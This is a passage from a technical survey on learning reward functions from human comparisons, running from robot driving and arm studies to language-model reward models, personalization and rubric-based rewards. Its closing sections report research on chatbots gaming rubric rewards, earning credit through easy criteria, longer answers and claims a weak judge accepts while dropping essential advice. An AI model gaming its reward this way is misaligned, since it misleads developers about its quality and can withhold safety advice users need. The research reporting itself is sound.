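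The harm shrank when the learner assumed that people make more mistakes. In the line-fitting simulations, assuming ten times as much noise removed the harm, almost entirely because the learner drew weaker conclusions rather than because it chose different points. In the passenger example, setting β to 0.2 would lower the odds after ten answers from 148:1 to 2.7:1, but the learner would reach correct conclusions just as slowly.

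Another option is to choose questions that better represent the cases the learner will face. *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying* (2025) tests rules that balance representativeness against informativeness. In one severely misspecified regression, these rules did worse than random sampling when they weighted informativeness far more heavily than representativeness, but otherwise stayed competitive.

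Keswani and colleagues tested missing features by simulating people who judged by a weighted sum of features, some of which the learner couldn't see. The more features were missing, the less accurate the learner was after 30 comparisons, and the smaller the advantage of active questions over random ones. With many missing, the two were about equally good. The researchers also simulated people who used simple if-then rules, which a weighted sum can't represent. For these people, active questions did no better than random ones, and sometimes did worse, when there were few features, but one of the two active methods did slightly better when there were many.

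The rule for choosing questions also matters. *Policy Learning via Active Preference Collection with Applications to AI Prompt Routing* (2026) reports that existing rules based on informativeness sometimes did worse than uniform random sampling under the Bradley–Terry–Luce answer model. The paper's own adaptive rule often did much better than random sampling, and still did better when the model was wrong.

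Choosing questions at random helps with the passenger's problem only if the set of drives includes slow, jerky ones and fast, smooth ones. If every fast drive in the set is jerky, random questions will lead to the same wrong weight on speed, but more slowly.

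## Can the features be learned as well, and at what cost?

A learner can represent a passenger's dislike of jerky driving only if it has some measure of jerkiness. If the engineer didn't write one, it has to come from somewhere else. Researchers have tried several sources, and their main tests asked very different things of people:

| Source of the features | What people provided | Did the learner choose its questions? |
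|---|---|---|
| One learned feature, added to a hand-designed list | 100 comparisons each from 15 people | Yes, but using only the hand-designed features |
| Lessons about one feature at a time | Ten guided movements per feature, then demonstrations or corrections | No |
| Judgements of similarity | 100 judgements and 100 comparisons each from ten people | No |
| A language model | Three demonstrations per task, on a real robot | No |
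| None: a neural network computes the reward from raw states | 68 comparisons, answered by a formula | Yes, for 60 of them |

### How a new feature changes old answers

Suppose an engineer adds a smoothness feature after the passenger has answered ten questions. The learner still has the trajectories, so it can compute the new feature for each one and reuse the old answers. In every question, the passenger picked the drive that was slower by 0.5. If that drive was also smoother by 0.5, a weight of −1 on speed alone gives each answer a probability of 0.62, and so does a weight of +1 on smoothness alone. With speed as the only feature, the answers made it almost certain that the passenger disliked speed, but with both features, a preference for smoothness explains them equally well.

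Another question of the same kind can't separate these two candidates, so its information gain is zero. A choice between a slow, jerky drive and a fast, smooth one would yield 0.044 bits, so an active learner would select that pair instead. A new feature is therefore most useful if it is added while the learner can still select questions, because the earlier answers may not contain the evidence needed to set its weight.

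### Adding one learned feature

*Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* keeps the four hand-designed driving features and adds a fifth, which a neural network learns from the person's answers. The reward at each moment is

r = w_hc·φ_hc + w_nn φ_nn,

where "hc" marks the hand-coded features and "nn" the neural network's feature. The network has four inputs: the car's position across the road, its distance from the other car, its heading and its speed. These feed 100 hidden units and then a single output. A tanh function keeps the output between −1 and 1, so that its scale is similar to that of the hand-designed features. The network has about 600 adjustable parameters, while the hand-designed features need only four weights.

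Learning took place in two phases. First, 15 licensed drivers each answered 100 active questions, and the usual Bayesian update estimated the weights of the four hand-designed features. The researchers then trained a separate network for each person on the first 70 answers, adjusting it to maximize the probability of that person's choices. They repeated the training 40 times from random starting points and kept the five networks that best predicted the other 30 answers. The weights of the hand-designed features started from their first-phase estimates and changed only once every 20 rounds of training.

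Everyone also answered the same 75 test questions. The learned feature improved the predictions for 14 of the 15 people by 2 to 21 percentage points, or roughly 2 to 16 more answers predicted correctly. The gains were small for people whose answers the hand-designed features already predicted well. User 3, the only person who didn't benefit, had the most accurately predicted answers before the network was added.

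The learned feature also made the cars drive differently for different people. With the hand-designed features alone, the best of 10,000 candidate drives was almost identical for everyone except one person, who had often chosen to drive backwards. With the learned feature added, all the best drives except user 3's stayed on the road and avoided collisions. The learned feature therefore hurt the results most for the person whose preferences the hand-designed features described best. With 600 parameters and 70 answers, the network can easily fit noise in the data.

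These results support adding a learned feature when the hand-designed ones predict poorly, but they don't show exactly how much it contributes, because training also readjusted the four original weights, which could account for part of the improvement. The researchers also tried adding more than one learned feature, but the extra ones were redundant and didn't improve performance much.

### What the network could and couldn't learn

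In a plot for one driver, user 1, the learned feature peaked sharply when the car pointed straight down the road. It was highest when the car was just to the left of the other car, and lower when the car was very near the other car or outside the lanes. The network had combined heading, collision avoidance and lane keeping into one number, so the feature has no obvious name that a robot could use in a question.

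The plot was also symmetrical, so being ahead of the other car was worth as much as being behind it. The network's only input about the other car's position was the distance between the cars, which is the same in both cases. When the researchers added a fifth input, the gap along the road divided by the difference in speed, they found that user 1 preferred to be in front. The extra input didn't have the same effect for every user. An engineer still had to choose the network's inputs, and a poor choice ruled out some preferences, just as a missing feature would.

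The network still cannot learn to recognize jerkiness, but for a different reason. It assigns a value to each moment separately, and the reward adds these values up. If a car's speed alternates between 0.9 and 1.1, the total is roughly the average of the totals for a steady 0.9 and a steady 1.1. The jerky drive can therefore never rank below both steady ones, although most passengers would rank it last. To learn that preference, the network would need an input that covers more than one moment, such as acceleration.

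The questions were also poorly suited to finding a new feature. The learner chose them using only the hand-designed features, and the test questions came from random settings of the hand-designed weights. Any variation in other qualities was accidental, so the test provides little evidence about drives that differ mainly in those qualities. The researchers suggest alternating between learning the feature and asking questions, which would let the learner ask about its new feature and use the answers to correct it.

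### Teaching a feature by hand

The learner has to infer from comparisons both what matters and how much it matters. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2022) separated the two tasks. To teach a robot arm about distance from a laptop, a person places the robot's hand directly above the laptop and guides it away until the distance seems safe. Along this movement, called a feature trace, the feature's value should fall steadily from its highest at the start to its lowest at the end.

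The person doesn't have to put a number on any position, because the order of the positions is enough. A neural network learns the feature from pairs of states, using the same formula that the learner uses to compare trajectories, but with the feature's value in place of the reward.

Traces in these experiments averaged 31 states, which gives 465 ordered pairs per trace. Ten traces give 4,650, though many of these pairs carry nearly the same information. Training also pushes the starting points of all the traces towards one value and their end points towards another. Without this step, values would still fall along each trace, but they wouldn't be comparable between traces. A person can override the default by stating, for example, that a trace starts at only half the maximum.

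Bobu and colleagues themselves first taught a real robot arm six features. Four traces were enough for height above the table or distance from the laptop. A more complicated feature, which penalised passing over or between two objects, needed more traces, and the network still learned only its general shape. They also found it surprisingly hard to train on the arm's positions and orientations together, because the two were correlated in the data. They therefore gave each network only one kind of input, and had to decide in advance which kind each feature needed.

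The researchers then asked 12 people to teach three features by dragging a simulated arm with a mouse, using ten traces for each. The resulting features were much closer to the experts' than to an untrained network's, and didn't differ statistically significantly from the experts' (p = 0.096). Several participants knew which movements they wanted to make but found the mouse frustrating. Most had technical backgrounds, and the researchers told them which features to teach.

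### Does a taught feature improve the reward?

Bobu and colleagues combined feature traces with the earlier test for unexplained corrections. When someone pushes the arm and no listed feature explains the push well, the robot asks for traces of the missing feature. It adds the new feature with a weight of zero, then uses the original push to update that weight, so the person's first correction still counts.

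They compared this method with a deep network that learned the reward from demonstrations. Both methods received the known features and had to learn about one missing feature. With one to ten traces or demonstrations, the taught feature gave a reward closer to the true one and better robot movements. This remained true when novices taught the feature in the simulator, even though the deep network learned from experts' demonstrations on the real arm.

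The results were weaker when the robot started with no features. When experts taught two or three features separately, the combined reward was better than the deep network's, though the deep network produced equally good movements for a reward that depended only on height above the table. When novices taught all the features, the combined reward was not reliably better, because errors in the separate features carried over into it. The deep network again learned from expert demonstrations, so this comparison favored it.

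The robot didn't choose where the traces should start. Bobu and colleagues suggest training several networks and asking for traces from places where the networks' outputs differ, but left this for future work. Once the robot has the new feature, it can compute ψ and use the ordinary rules for choosing comparisons. Bobu and colleagues expect the features to work with comparisons, but tested them only with demonstrations and corrections.

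Feature traces also require the person to know what is missing and how to show it. Someone may want the robot to feel more comfortable to work with but not know which movement would steadily lower "comfort" from start to finish. A trace orders individual states, so a passenger couldn't use one to teach jerkiness unless each state included acceleration. The robot may also fail to ask for a trace if a feature it already has happens to explain the person's correction.

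### Asking which trajectories are alike

People can notice a difference without being able to name it. In *SIRL*, Bobu, Liu and colleagues (2023) used this ability by showing people three trajectories and asking which two were most similar. Suppose the passenger sees one drive that is fast and smooth, one that is slow and smooth, and one that is slow and jerky. If they pair the two smooth drives, their answer suggests that smoothness matters more to them than speed.

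There are three possible answers, so each question gives at most 1.58 bits. A neural network turns every trajectory into a short list of numbers, φ(ξ), and training moves similar trajectories closer together. If P and Q are the similar pair and N is the odd one out, the training loss is

max(d(P, Q) − d(P, N) + α, 0) + max(d(P, Q) − d(Q, N) + α, 0),

where d is the squared distance between two lists. The loss reaches zero when N is further from both P and Q than they are from each other, by a margin of at least α. The learner then fits a reward to the new features from ordinary comparisons.

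These judgements don't depend on which trajectory someone prefers. Someone who wants the robot's cup near the laptop and someone who wants it far away can still agree that two paths keep about the same distance from the laptop. People with different preferences can therefore help build one set of features, and a new user only needs to answer the preference comparisons.

Learning features from similarity questions takes many answers. In a simulated arm task, each trajectory consisted of 2,037 numbers, and the simulated people judged similarity by four features. The learned features were no better than an untrained network's after 100 questions, but after 1,000 they led to more accurate predictions of preferences than any alternative tested. One alternative learned its features from comparisons by several simulated people with different preferences. It often did worse than an untrained network,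 probably because it picked up coincidences in those people's answers.

In the user study, ten people each answered 100 similarity questions, and Bobu and colleagues pooled the answers. The resulting features were twice as good as an untrained network's at predicting the cup's height and its distance from the laptop. They also improved predictions of people's preferences (p = 0.025), including those of people whose similarity answers were left out (p = 0.043), but the improvement was much smaller than in the simulations. Some participants struggled when both features changed at once, because they had to decide which difference mattered more. The researchers had also told everyone which two features mattered, so the study doesn't show that similarity questions can reveal a feature nobody expected.

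All the similarity questions were random, and Bobu and colleagues suggest that active selection could reduce the number needed. The learned features are also hard to name. The loss depends only on the distances between lists, which stay the same when all the lists are rotated together, so one number in a list may mix height with distance from the laptop. A weighted sum can still use such a mixture, but the robot can't ask someone whether it was the reason for their choice.

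### Asking a language model for the missing feature

Peng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations*, transferred the work of naming features to a language model. Their method, ALGAE, starts with one feature, distance to the goal, and then repeats the following steps:

1. Fit the feature weights to a person's demonstrations.
2. Compute the robot's best trajectory under those weights.
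3. Give GPT-4o this trajectory, a demonstration and a description of the task, and ask for the one feature that best explains the difference.
4. Ask GPT-4o for code that computes the feature, and add it to the list.

The process stops when the robot's trajectory is close enough to the demonstration. The reward remains a weighted sum, and each feature has a name and a formula that an engineer can check. Adding one feature at a time also keeps the list short. When the researchers asked the language model for all the relevant features at once, it tended to include many irrelevant ones.

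Peng and colleagues tested ALGAE on a simulated arm carrying coffee, with one feature missing in each test. They compared it with a language model that set both the features and the weights without seeing a demonstration. The scores below run from 0 for the worst trajectory to 1 for the best:

| Missing feature | ALGAE, new goal | Language model alone, new goal | ALGAE, object moved | Language model alone, object moved |
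|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to the laptop | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.93 | 0.61 |
| Height above the table | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Angle of the cup | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| Distance to the person | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.53 |

ALGAE did clearly better on the laptop, but the other differences were small compared with the variation between the three repetitions. ALGAE made no difference for distance to the person. In much simpler grid worlds, it scored at least 0.99 on every test. It also outperformed the language model alone on a real Spot, a four-legged robot with an arm, after three demonstrations per task. The gap was wider there than in simulation because the cluttered room gave the language model more irrelevant objects to include.

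The arm experiment made the missing features fairly easy to guess. The prompt listed the positions of the laptop and the person, gave the height of the tabletop, and described the cup as fragile and at risk of slipping. Those details point to all four features in the test. A preference about something less obvious, such as motor noise, would have been harder to guess.

The stopping rule had an even larger advantage, because it compared the two trajectories using the true features, including the one ALGAE was trying to find. A real robot wouldn't have these, so a person would have to judge whether its behaviour was good enough. Peng and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that the method works only when the language model's priors match what the person wants. Models have improved greatly since GPT-4o and would probably write better formulas, but better programming wouldn't let them infer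 an unusual preference that the demonstrations don't reveal.

ALGAE uses no preference queries, though a comparison also supplies a better and a worse trajectory that a language model could try to explain. *Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction* (Peng, Bobu and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to active questioning. Its language model suggests hidden preferences that might explain a change in someone's behaviour, then selects the parts of the scene the robot should consider. When the model is uncertain which preference is right, the method can query the person directly.

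Language models can also shorten a list of features. In Merker and colleagues' 2026 study, GPT-5.2 marked irrelevant features so that the learner could hold their weights near zero. If the model marks a relevant feature by mistake, that feature's weight becomes harder to learn. A mistake in ALGAE can instead add a plausible but wrong feature. If that feature varies with the right one in the demonstrations, the learner will fit weights to it just as well.

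### Learning the reward from raw states

A neural network can also compute the reward directly from the robot's state, with no separate list of features. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano et al., 2017) made this approach well known. Human raters answered 700 questions for a simulated robot task and 5,500 for an Atari game. Lee, Smith and Abbeel introduced PEBBLE in 2021 to reduce the number of answers needed. The robot first practised without a reward, and the method then relabelled the robot's past experience as the learned reward changed.

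Both methods represented uncertainty by training several networks and checking where their predictions disagreed. Each additional sample requires training another network, which takes much more computation than drawing another four-number weight vector. With only a few networks, the uncertainty estimate is also rough.

*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* presents PreferenceEKF, a method that needs less computation because it tracks uncertainty along only 200 directions in the space of the network's parameters. The network in the main tests has two hidden layers of 64 units, which gives 5,377 parameters when the state has 17 numbers. Using 200 directions cuts the covariance matrix for that network from about 29 million entries to 40,000.

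To find these directions, the method trains the network on eight answered questions, saves 200 snapshots of its parameters along the way, and applies a standard technique called singular value decomposition to them. Every allowed network has the form

θ = θ* + Az,

where θ* is the last snapshot, z is a list of 200 numbers, and A converts those numbers into changes to all the parameters. The method keeps a bell-shaped distribution over z, much as the standard method keeps a posterior over w. (A version that uses random directions doesn't need the eight answers, and it still did better than the alternatives when none of them had any initial data.)

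After each new answer, an extended Kalman filter shifts the centre of the distribution in proportion to the difference between the answer and the predicted probability. It also narrows the spread, without retraining on earlier answers. To choose the next question, the learner draws 100 values of z, turns each into a network, and computes information gain from the networks' predictions, using the same formula that *Asking Easy Questions* uses for a weighted sum.

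### What 60 active questions achieved

The researchers tested PreferenceEKF on 12 simulated control tasks, including running, twirling a pen and moving through mazes. After the eight initial answers, each learner asked 60 questions from a pool of 150,000 pairs. A formula generated the answers, and roughly 5 to 15 per cent of them were wrong.

The next table compares five ways of tracking a network's uncertainty. The score measures how well and how quickly each learner came to predict new answers.

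| Method | Gain from active over random questions | p-value for that gain | Amount behind PreferenceEKF |
|---|---|---|---|
| PreferenceEKF | 0.01 | 0.077 | – |
| Five separately trained networks | 0.12 | < 0.001 | 0.05 |
| Dropout: one network with random parts switched off | −0.02 | 0.825 | 0.25 |
| Laplace: a bell-shaped approximation around one trained network | 0.04 | 0.011 | 0.21 |
| Last-layer sampling: Monte Carlo sampling of the final layer's parameters only | 0.03 | < 0.001 | 0.01 |

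PreferenceEKF did significantly better than every method except last-layer sampling. An active run took about 12 minutes with PreferenceEKF and 13 hours with last-layer sampling. But PreferenceEKF did not do significantly better when it chose questions actively than when it chose them at random. The method makes information gain fast enough to use with a neural network, but most of its success here came from how it learned from the answers.

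The researchers also used crowdsourced answers from real people. None of the five methods predicted these well, and actively chosen questions didn't beat random ones for any of them. The researchers suggest that the data mixed different people's preferences, which a distribution with a single peak can't represent. That explanation is reasonable, but the method still hasn't been tested successfully on one real person's comparisons.

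Better predictions didn't lead to better behaviour either. Robots trained with the learned rewards performed similarly across all five methods, and as well as or slightly worse than robots trained with the true reward. The robots learned from fixed collections of recorded behaviour, so they had little chance to discover new states in which the reward was wrong. In Tien and colleagues' experiments, where robots could explore freely, a neural reward failed badly even when trained on 52,326 error-free comparisons. The results here, obtained with 68 answers, are therefore weak evidence that a neural reward can be as safe to optimise as a short list of good features, and the study didn't compare the two directly.

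### What replaces the feature list

In PreferenceEKF, a correct answer does little to fix a confident mistake, because the size of each update includes the factor p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability of an answer. This factor is 0.25 when p is 0.5, but only about 0.01 when p is 0.99. The same factor limits the harm a careless answer can do to a confident prediction. The results were also sensitive to the assumed amount of noise. With some settings the network overfitted after a few questions, and with others it barely learned.

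The 200 directions also restrict what the learner can represent, much as a feature list does. If no network of the form θ* + Az matches the person's preferences, the learner won't find one however many questions the person answers. An engineer can read a list of four features and notice that jerk is missing, but can't check 200 directions in a network's parameters this way. This network scores each state separately and adds up the scores, so it can't penalise jerky motion unless individual states contain evidence of it.

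For tasks with camera images, the researchers took a network already trained to recognise objects in photographs, adjusted it using 150 answered comparisons, and used it to reduce each image to 512 numbers. PreferenceEKF learned a reward from those numbers and did about as well as a set of separately trained networks. The 512 features were learned rather than written by an engineer, but they stayed fixed once active questioning began.

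## Do the reward models of language models have the same limits?

When Bıyık and Sadigh called the weighted sum a mild assumption in their Stanford AI Lab post, their reason was that the features could be embeddings. An embedding is the list of numbers that a neural network computes from its input. Developers of chatbots now build reward models in much this way. A language model reads a prompt and a response and turns them into an embedding, and a final layer multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, write this as

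r(x, y) = w·F(x, y),

where x is the prompt, y is the response, and F is everything in the network before the final layer. The answer model is also the same as in robotics. If F is fixed, the only difference from R(ξ) = w·φ(ξ) is that nobody wrote the features.

### What an embedding gains and loses

The main advantage of a learned embedding is that an engineer doesn't have to foresee that some readers will dislike jargon or a condescending tone. A network trained on a great deal of text probably represents both in some form. But two responses with the same embedding still get the same reward, as two drives with the same features do. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on an informative embedding.

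The drawback is that there are many more weights to learn. The final layer of a small language model can have about 2,000. By the earlier counting argument, an alignment of 0.95 would take at least 3,400 bits, compared with about 7 for four features. No one person will answer that many questions, so developers usually pool tens of thousands of comparisons from many people.

Like other learned features, the numbers in an embedding have no names, and nobody chooses which qualities count. An engineer can keep the length of an answer out of a hand-designed reward by not listing it as a feature, but an embedding will usually reflect length anyway. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues point out in *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) that reward models trained on preferences tend to overfit to length, formatting quirks and the biases of the people who labelled the data.

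### Choosing comparisons on an embedding

The math of active querying still applies because the last step is still a weighted sum. Each comparison adds p(1 − p)ψψᵀ to the Fisher information matrix, I, but ψ is now the difference between two embeddings. The inverse of I approximates the covariance of the estimated weights w. The D-optimal rule from classical experimental design picks the set of comparisons that maximizes the determinant of I, which minimizes the volume of uncertainty about w.

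With two features and two comparisons whose ψ vectors have length 1, the determinant is easy to compute:

| Directions of the two ψ vectors | Predicted answers | Determinant of I |
|---|---|---|
| The same | Both 50–50 | 0 |
| 30 degrees apart | Both 50–50 | 0.016 |
| At right angles | Both 50–50 | 0.063 |
| At right angles | One 50–50, one 99 per cent certain | 0.002 |

The rule therefore avoids near-copies and questions with obvious answers. Shen and colleagues compare a question with an obvious answer to a chess match between a world champion and a beginner, which reveals little about either player. Showing the same response twice makes ψ zero and adds nothing to I, so the rule doesn't share the flaw in volume removal. When the learner picks one question at a time and counts its earlier answers, the rule reduces to the sample-free score from the Stanford slides.

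One complication is that the features change during training. Shen and colleagues feed fixed language-model embeddings into a small network with three hidden layers, and apply the rule to the last hidden layer. They retrain the whole network after each batch of answers, so the features are no longer quite the same as when they chose the questions.

The experiment tested eight selection rules with three language models of 2 to 8 billion parameters, on two sets of prompts about helpfulness and harmlessness. Each round used 500 prompts with ten responses each, which gives 22,500 possible pairs, and each rule chose 125 to 1,000 pairs from a sample of 20,000. The D-optimal rule and a version of it that accounts for earlier answers needed the fewest labels to train a reward model to rank responses, and their results varied least between runs. Small batches with frequent retraining worked better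 than large ones. An existing reward model supplied all the labels and the correct answers for the final test. The experiment therefore measures how quickly one reward model can copy another, and human judgments may be harder to copy.

### Near-ties, large gaps or random pairs?

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue that D-optimality is the wrong objective because it reduces overall uncertainty about the weights, even when the learner already knows which response is better. Suppose the learner thinks that the reward gap is between 1 and 5 for one pair of responses, and between −0.2 and 0.3 for another. The first gap is more uncertain, but the learner already knows it is positive, so Zhao and Jun would ask about the second pair. Their rules for choosing queries beat existing ones on real preference datasets and synthetic data, both at predicting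 preferences and at picking the best of several responses.

Their guarantee treats every wrongly ranked pair as equally bad, though, and near-ties are both the hardest pairs to settle and the least costly to get wrong. If the true gap is 0.1, the answer model predicts that people choose the better response 52.5 per cent of the time. If the learner could ask only about that pair, it would need about 1,100 answers for the majority to be right with 95 per cent probability. (In practice, answers about other pairs help too, because they share the same weights.)

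Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, instead look for pairs with a large gap in estimated reward, to get comparisons that are good for training a chatbot as well as a reward model. For each prompt, 30 open-weight models write responses, and a set of small networks on top of a fixed embedding estimates the reward of each response and the uncertainty of that estimate. One of their two selection rules draws two plausible reward functions, then pairs the best response under one with the worst response under the other. A language model labels the pairs. With as little as one-sixth of the labels, the resulting datasets did as well as or better than those from fixed selection methods.

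*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Lee and colleagues, 2026) found almost no benefit from active selection in direct preference optimisation, which adjusts a chatbot from comparisons without a separate reward model. Its selection rule first picked the prompts on which the chatbot was least certain what to write, then the pairs with the largest predicted gap. The resulting chatbot won no more often than one trained on random pairs, and each cycle took about 20 times as long. The rule did help in one fragile case, which used the small model Gemma-2B with a reward model for safety as the judge. There, training on random pairs lowered scores on general ability tests by 9.6 points on average, with huge variation between runs, while training on chosen pairs left them unchanged.

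The two studies may disagree because their pools of responses differ. Responses from thirty models vary widely in quality, which gives a selection rule more room to help, whereas responses from a single chatbot are more alike. Oh and colleagues' result shows that a rule can need a lot of computation and still do no better than random choice. It doesn't rule out active selection in general, because they tried only one rule, on models of up to 7 billion parameters.

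### Personal weights over shared features

Pooling answers solves the problem of too many weights, but it produces a single reward for everybody. Researchers at Google DeepMind have tried to recover the small personal weight vector of the robotics method without hand-designed features. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, write the reward for person h as

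r_h(x, y) = w_h·φ(x, y).

A language model learns a single φ, shared by everyone, from many people's comparisons, along with a separate w for each person. For a new person, the learner freezes φ and fits only that person's weights, which is again logistic regression on feature differences.

Barreto and colleagues tested the method on simulated people. They wrote 13 features of a response, such as its length and its number of adverbs, and each simulated person either liked or disliked each one, which allows 8,192 different people. The learner had no access to these features and had to learn its own from the comparisons. With 32 learned features, it predicted the choices of 500 new simulated people correctly about 70 per cent of the time after ten answers from each. Two large language models, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, were given the same ten answers in their prompts and did no better than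 chance.

Ten answers can't identify one of 8,192 equally likely people, since that takes 13 bits. Ten answers also leave a lot of error. If feature differences were equally likely to point in any direction, 70 per cent accuracy would correspond to an alignment score of only about 0.59. Accuracy was higher with 30 answers, and with 32 or more features it kept rising slightly beyond 30.

One of the comparisons tests Bıyık and Sadigh's reply directly. Barreto and colleagues took an ordinary reward model, trained without distinguishing between people, and refitted only its final layer to each new person. The refitted model did no better than the original. They conclude that features learned from pooled answers don't capture how people differ. Another possible reason is that the final layer has far more weights than ten answers can determine. Either way, having an embedding wasn't enough, because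 the features had to come from data that recorded who gave each answer.

The number of people in that data matters more than the number of comparisons each person answers. In Barreto and colleagues' error bound, some error remains no matter how many comparisons each person answers, and only adding people removes it. For a fixed total number of comparisons, the bound is lowest when each one comes from a different person.

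The simulated people judged by a weighted sum, so the method was bound to suit them. A more realistic test used existing reward models in place of people. The personal weights matched or significantly beat the alternatives in most cases, but those reward models already average over many people's preferences. Barreto and colleagues also note that engineers could add handcrafted features for agreed qualities such as safety and factuality, which would combine the two approaches.

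### Active questions about personal weights

*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) uses nearly the same model and chooses the questions actively. Its algorithm finds the direction in feature space where the person's weights are most uncertain, then has a language model write two responses that differ along it, much as Sadigh and colleagues generated pairs of drives from scratch. Fifteen questions chosen this way worked as well as more than 40 random ones. With 40 answers per person, using more than about six features brought little improvement, so a personal reward for text can use almost as few features as the hand-designed lists in robotics.

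Shenfeld and colleagues also tried the method on 28 volunteers. Each answered 15 questions and then compared GPT-4o's default responses with versions adapted to their learned weights. They preferred the adapted version 67 per cent of the time, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 57 to 77. The study didn't show anyone responses adapted to another person's weights, so part of the gain could come from changes most people like.

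The learned features came from simulated people with seven attributes, such as a taste for short or long answers. GPT-4 then gave each feature a label, such as "Informal vs. Formal", based on the responses that scored highest and lowest on it. Many labels resembled the original attributes. But these labels only describe examples and don't define the features the way a formula defines a hand-designed one. Each learned feature may also blend several qualities, as with the features learned from similarity judgements.

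### Rubrics bring back the written list

Since 2025, developers have also returned to features in plain words. A rubric is a list of criteria for a good response, such as "mentions that the drug is unsafe in pregnancy". A language model acting as judge decides whether a response meets each one, and the reward in Gunjal and colleagues' method is

r(x, y) = Σ wⱼcⱼ(x, y) / Σ wⱼ,

where cⱼ is 1 if the response meets criterion j and 0 otherwise. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) gives the same weighted sum as the general form.

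Unlike robotics features, the criteria in a rubric change with every prompt. A language model writes 7 to 20 of them for each prompt, usually from a reference answer. The weights also no longer come from people's comparisons. Gunjal and colleagues chose them by hand, with 1.0 for an essential criterion, 0.7 for an important one, 0.3 for an optional one and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall.

They also tried one fixed list of general criteria for all prompts, which is closest to the robotics method. It did worse because it left out what particular prompts required. The best results came from giving the judge the whole rubric and having it give a single score instead of using a fixed sum. On 1,000 medical prompts, a model trained this way scored 35.9 per cent, compared with 23.9 per cent for one trained on the judge's ratings without a rubric. With rubrics written by people, the score was 34.8 per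 cent. When the language model wrote the rubrics without seeing a reference answer, the score fell to 32.0 per cent.

Those comparisons were with language-model judges. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) compares rubrics with ordinary trained reward models, using a chatbot of 7 billion parameters. The table shows its results for one of the leading reward models of the time, Skywork:

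| Test (scores in per cent) | Before training | Trained with Skywork | Trained with checklists |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval: instructions a program can check, strict scoring | 72.5 | 68.0 | 72.6 |
| FollowBench: all constraints met | 71.4 | 69.5 | 75.3 |
| InFoBench: requirements met | 78.1 | 82.0 | 84.1 |
| Arena-Hard: general requests | 51.3 | 55.1 | 54.6 |
| AlpacaEval: general requests | 33.5 | 44.8 | 36.2 |

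Checklists did better when the user had stated the requirements, and the reward model did better on general requests, where people leave much of what they want unstated. The reward model was also better at predicting which of two responses people prefer. On safety questions it was right 93.0 per cent of the time, compared with 71.4 per cent for checklists. These results fit the idea that a written list covers less than an embedding but gives more control over what counts.

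Checklists also improved when the language model was first given responses of varying quality and listed the ways they could fail, instead of working from the instruction alone.

### How a chatbot can exploit a rubric

A weighted sum lets easy criteria make up for a serious failure. Suppose a rubric has one essential criterion (telling the patient to go to hospital), one important criterion and two optional ones. With Gunjal and colleagues' weights, a response that meets only the essential criterion scores 1.0/2.3, or 0.43. A response that leaves out this advice but meets the other three criteria scores 1.3/2.3, or 0.57. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) identifies this as a way for chatbots to exploit rubrics and describes an alternative in which a group of criteria counts only if the response meets all of them.

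Very different responses can also tie. In the same example, meeting the important criterion and one optional one earns as many points as meeting the essential one. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) replaces the fixed point values with a statistical model from educational testing, which estimates a response's quality from the criteria it meets. In the usual form of such a model, the estimate still depends on a weighted sum, but the weights reflect how well each criterion separates good responses from bad ones. This raised the average score on four sets of questions by 1.7 points. The method assumes that all the criteria measure the same underlying quality.

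Better weights can't make up for a criterion missing from the rubric. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separate the problem of missing criteria from mistakes by the judge in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter chatbot on medical and science questions, with either a weak or a strong judge, and checked the results with three frontier models.

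With the weak judge, many of the gains were false. By the end of training on medical questions, all three models rejected 65 per cent of the credit that the judge had newly given, up from 39 per cent at the start. With the strong judge, the rate stayed between 15 and 21 per cent. The weak judge typically erred by accepting a response that met only half of a two-part criterion. Robotics features largely avoid this error, because a simulator can compute quantities such as the distance between two cars exactly.

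Using a strong judge didn't fix the rubric's flaws, however. The three frontier models preferred the trained chatbot's medical responses on 85.8 per cent of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained chatbot's on 78.4 per cent when they judged overall quality without it. On a seven-point scale, training had raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

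Mahmoud and colleagues trace this to what the rubrics reward. About 90 per cent of the weight was for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9 per cent was for being correct or leaving something out. During training, the responses grew longer and contained more false claims. It is easier to list what a good answer should contain than all the ways it could go wrong. The evidence that the rubrics are the cause is correlational, since the researchers didn't retrain with a more balanced rubric. Also, language models rather than doctors judged overall quality.

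The checklist researchers had a similar problem early on, when their chatbot sometimes wrote an overview of a response instead of the response itself. They added a criterion to every list requiring a direct answer without irrelevant material, and gave it the maximum weight. This fix only works if somebody notices the fault. *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* (2026) instead proposes inferring missing dimensions of quality from people's overall preferences and using them alongside the written rubric, much as *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* added a learned feature to four hand-designed ones. The added dimensions have no written criteria, so a developer can't read them like the rest of the rubric.
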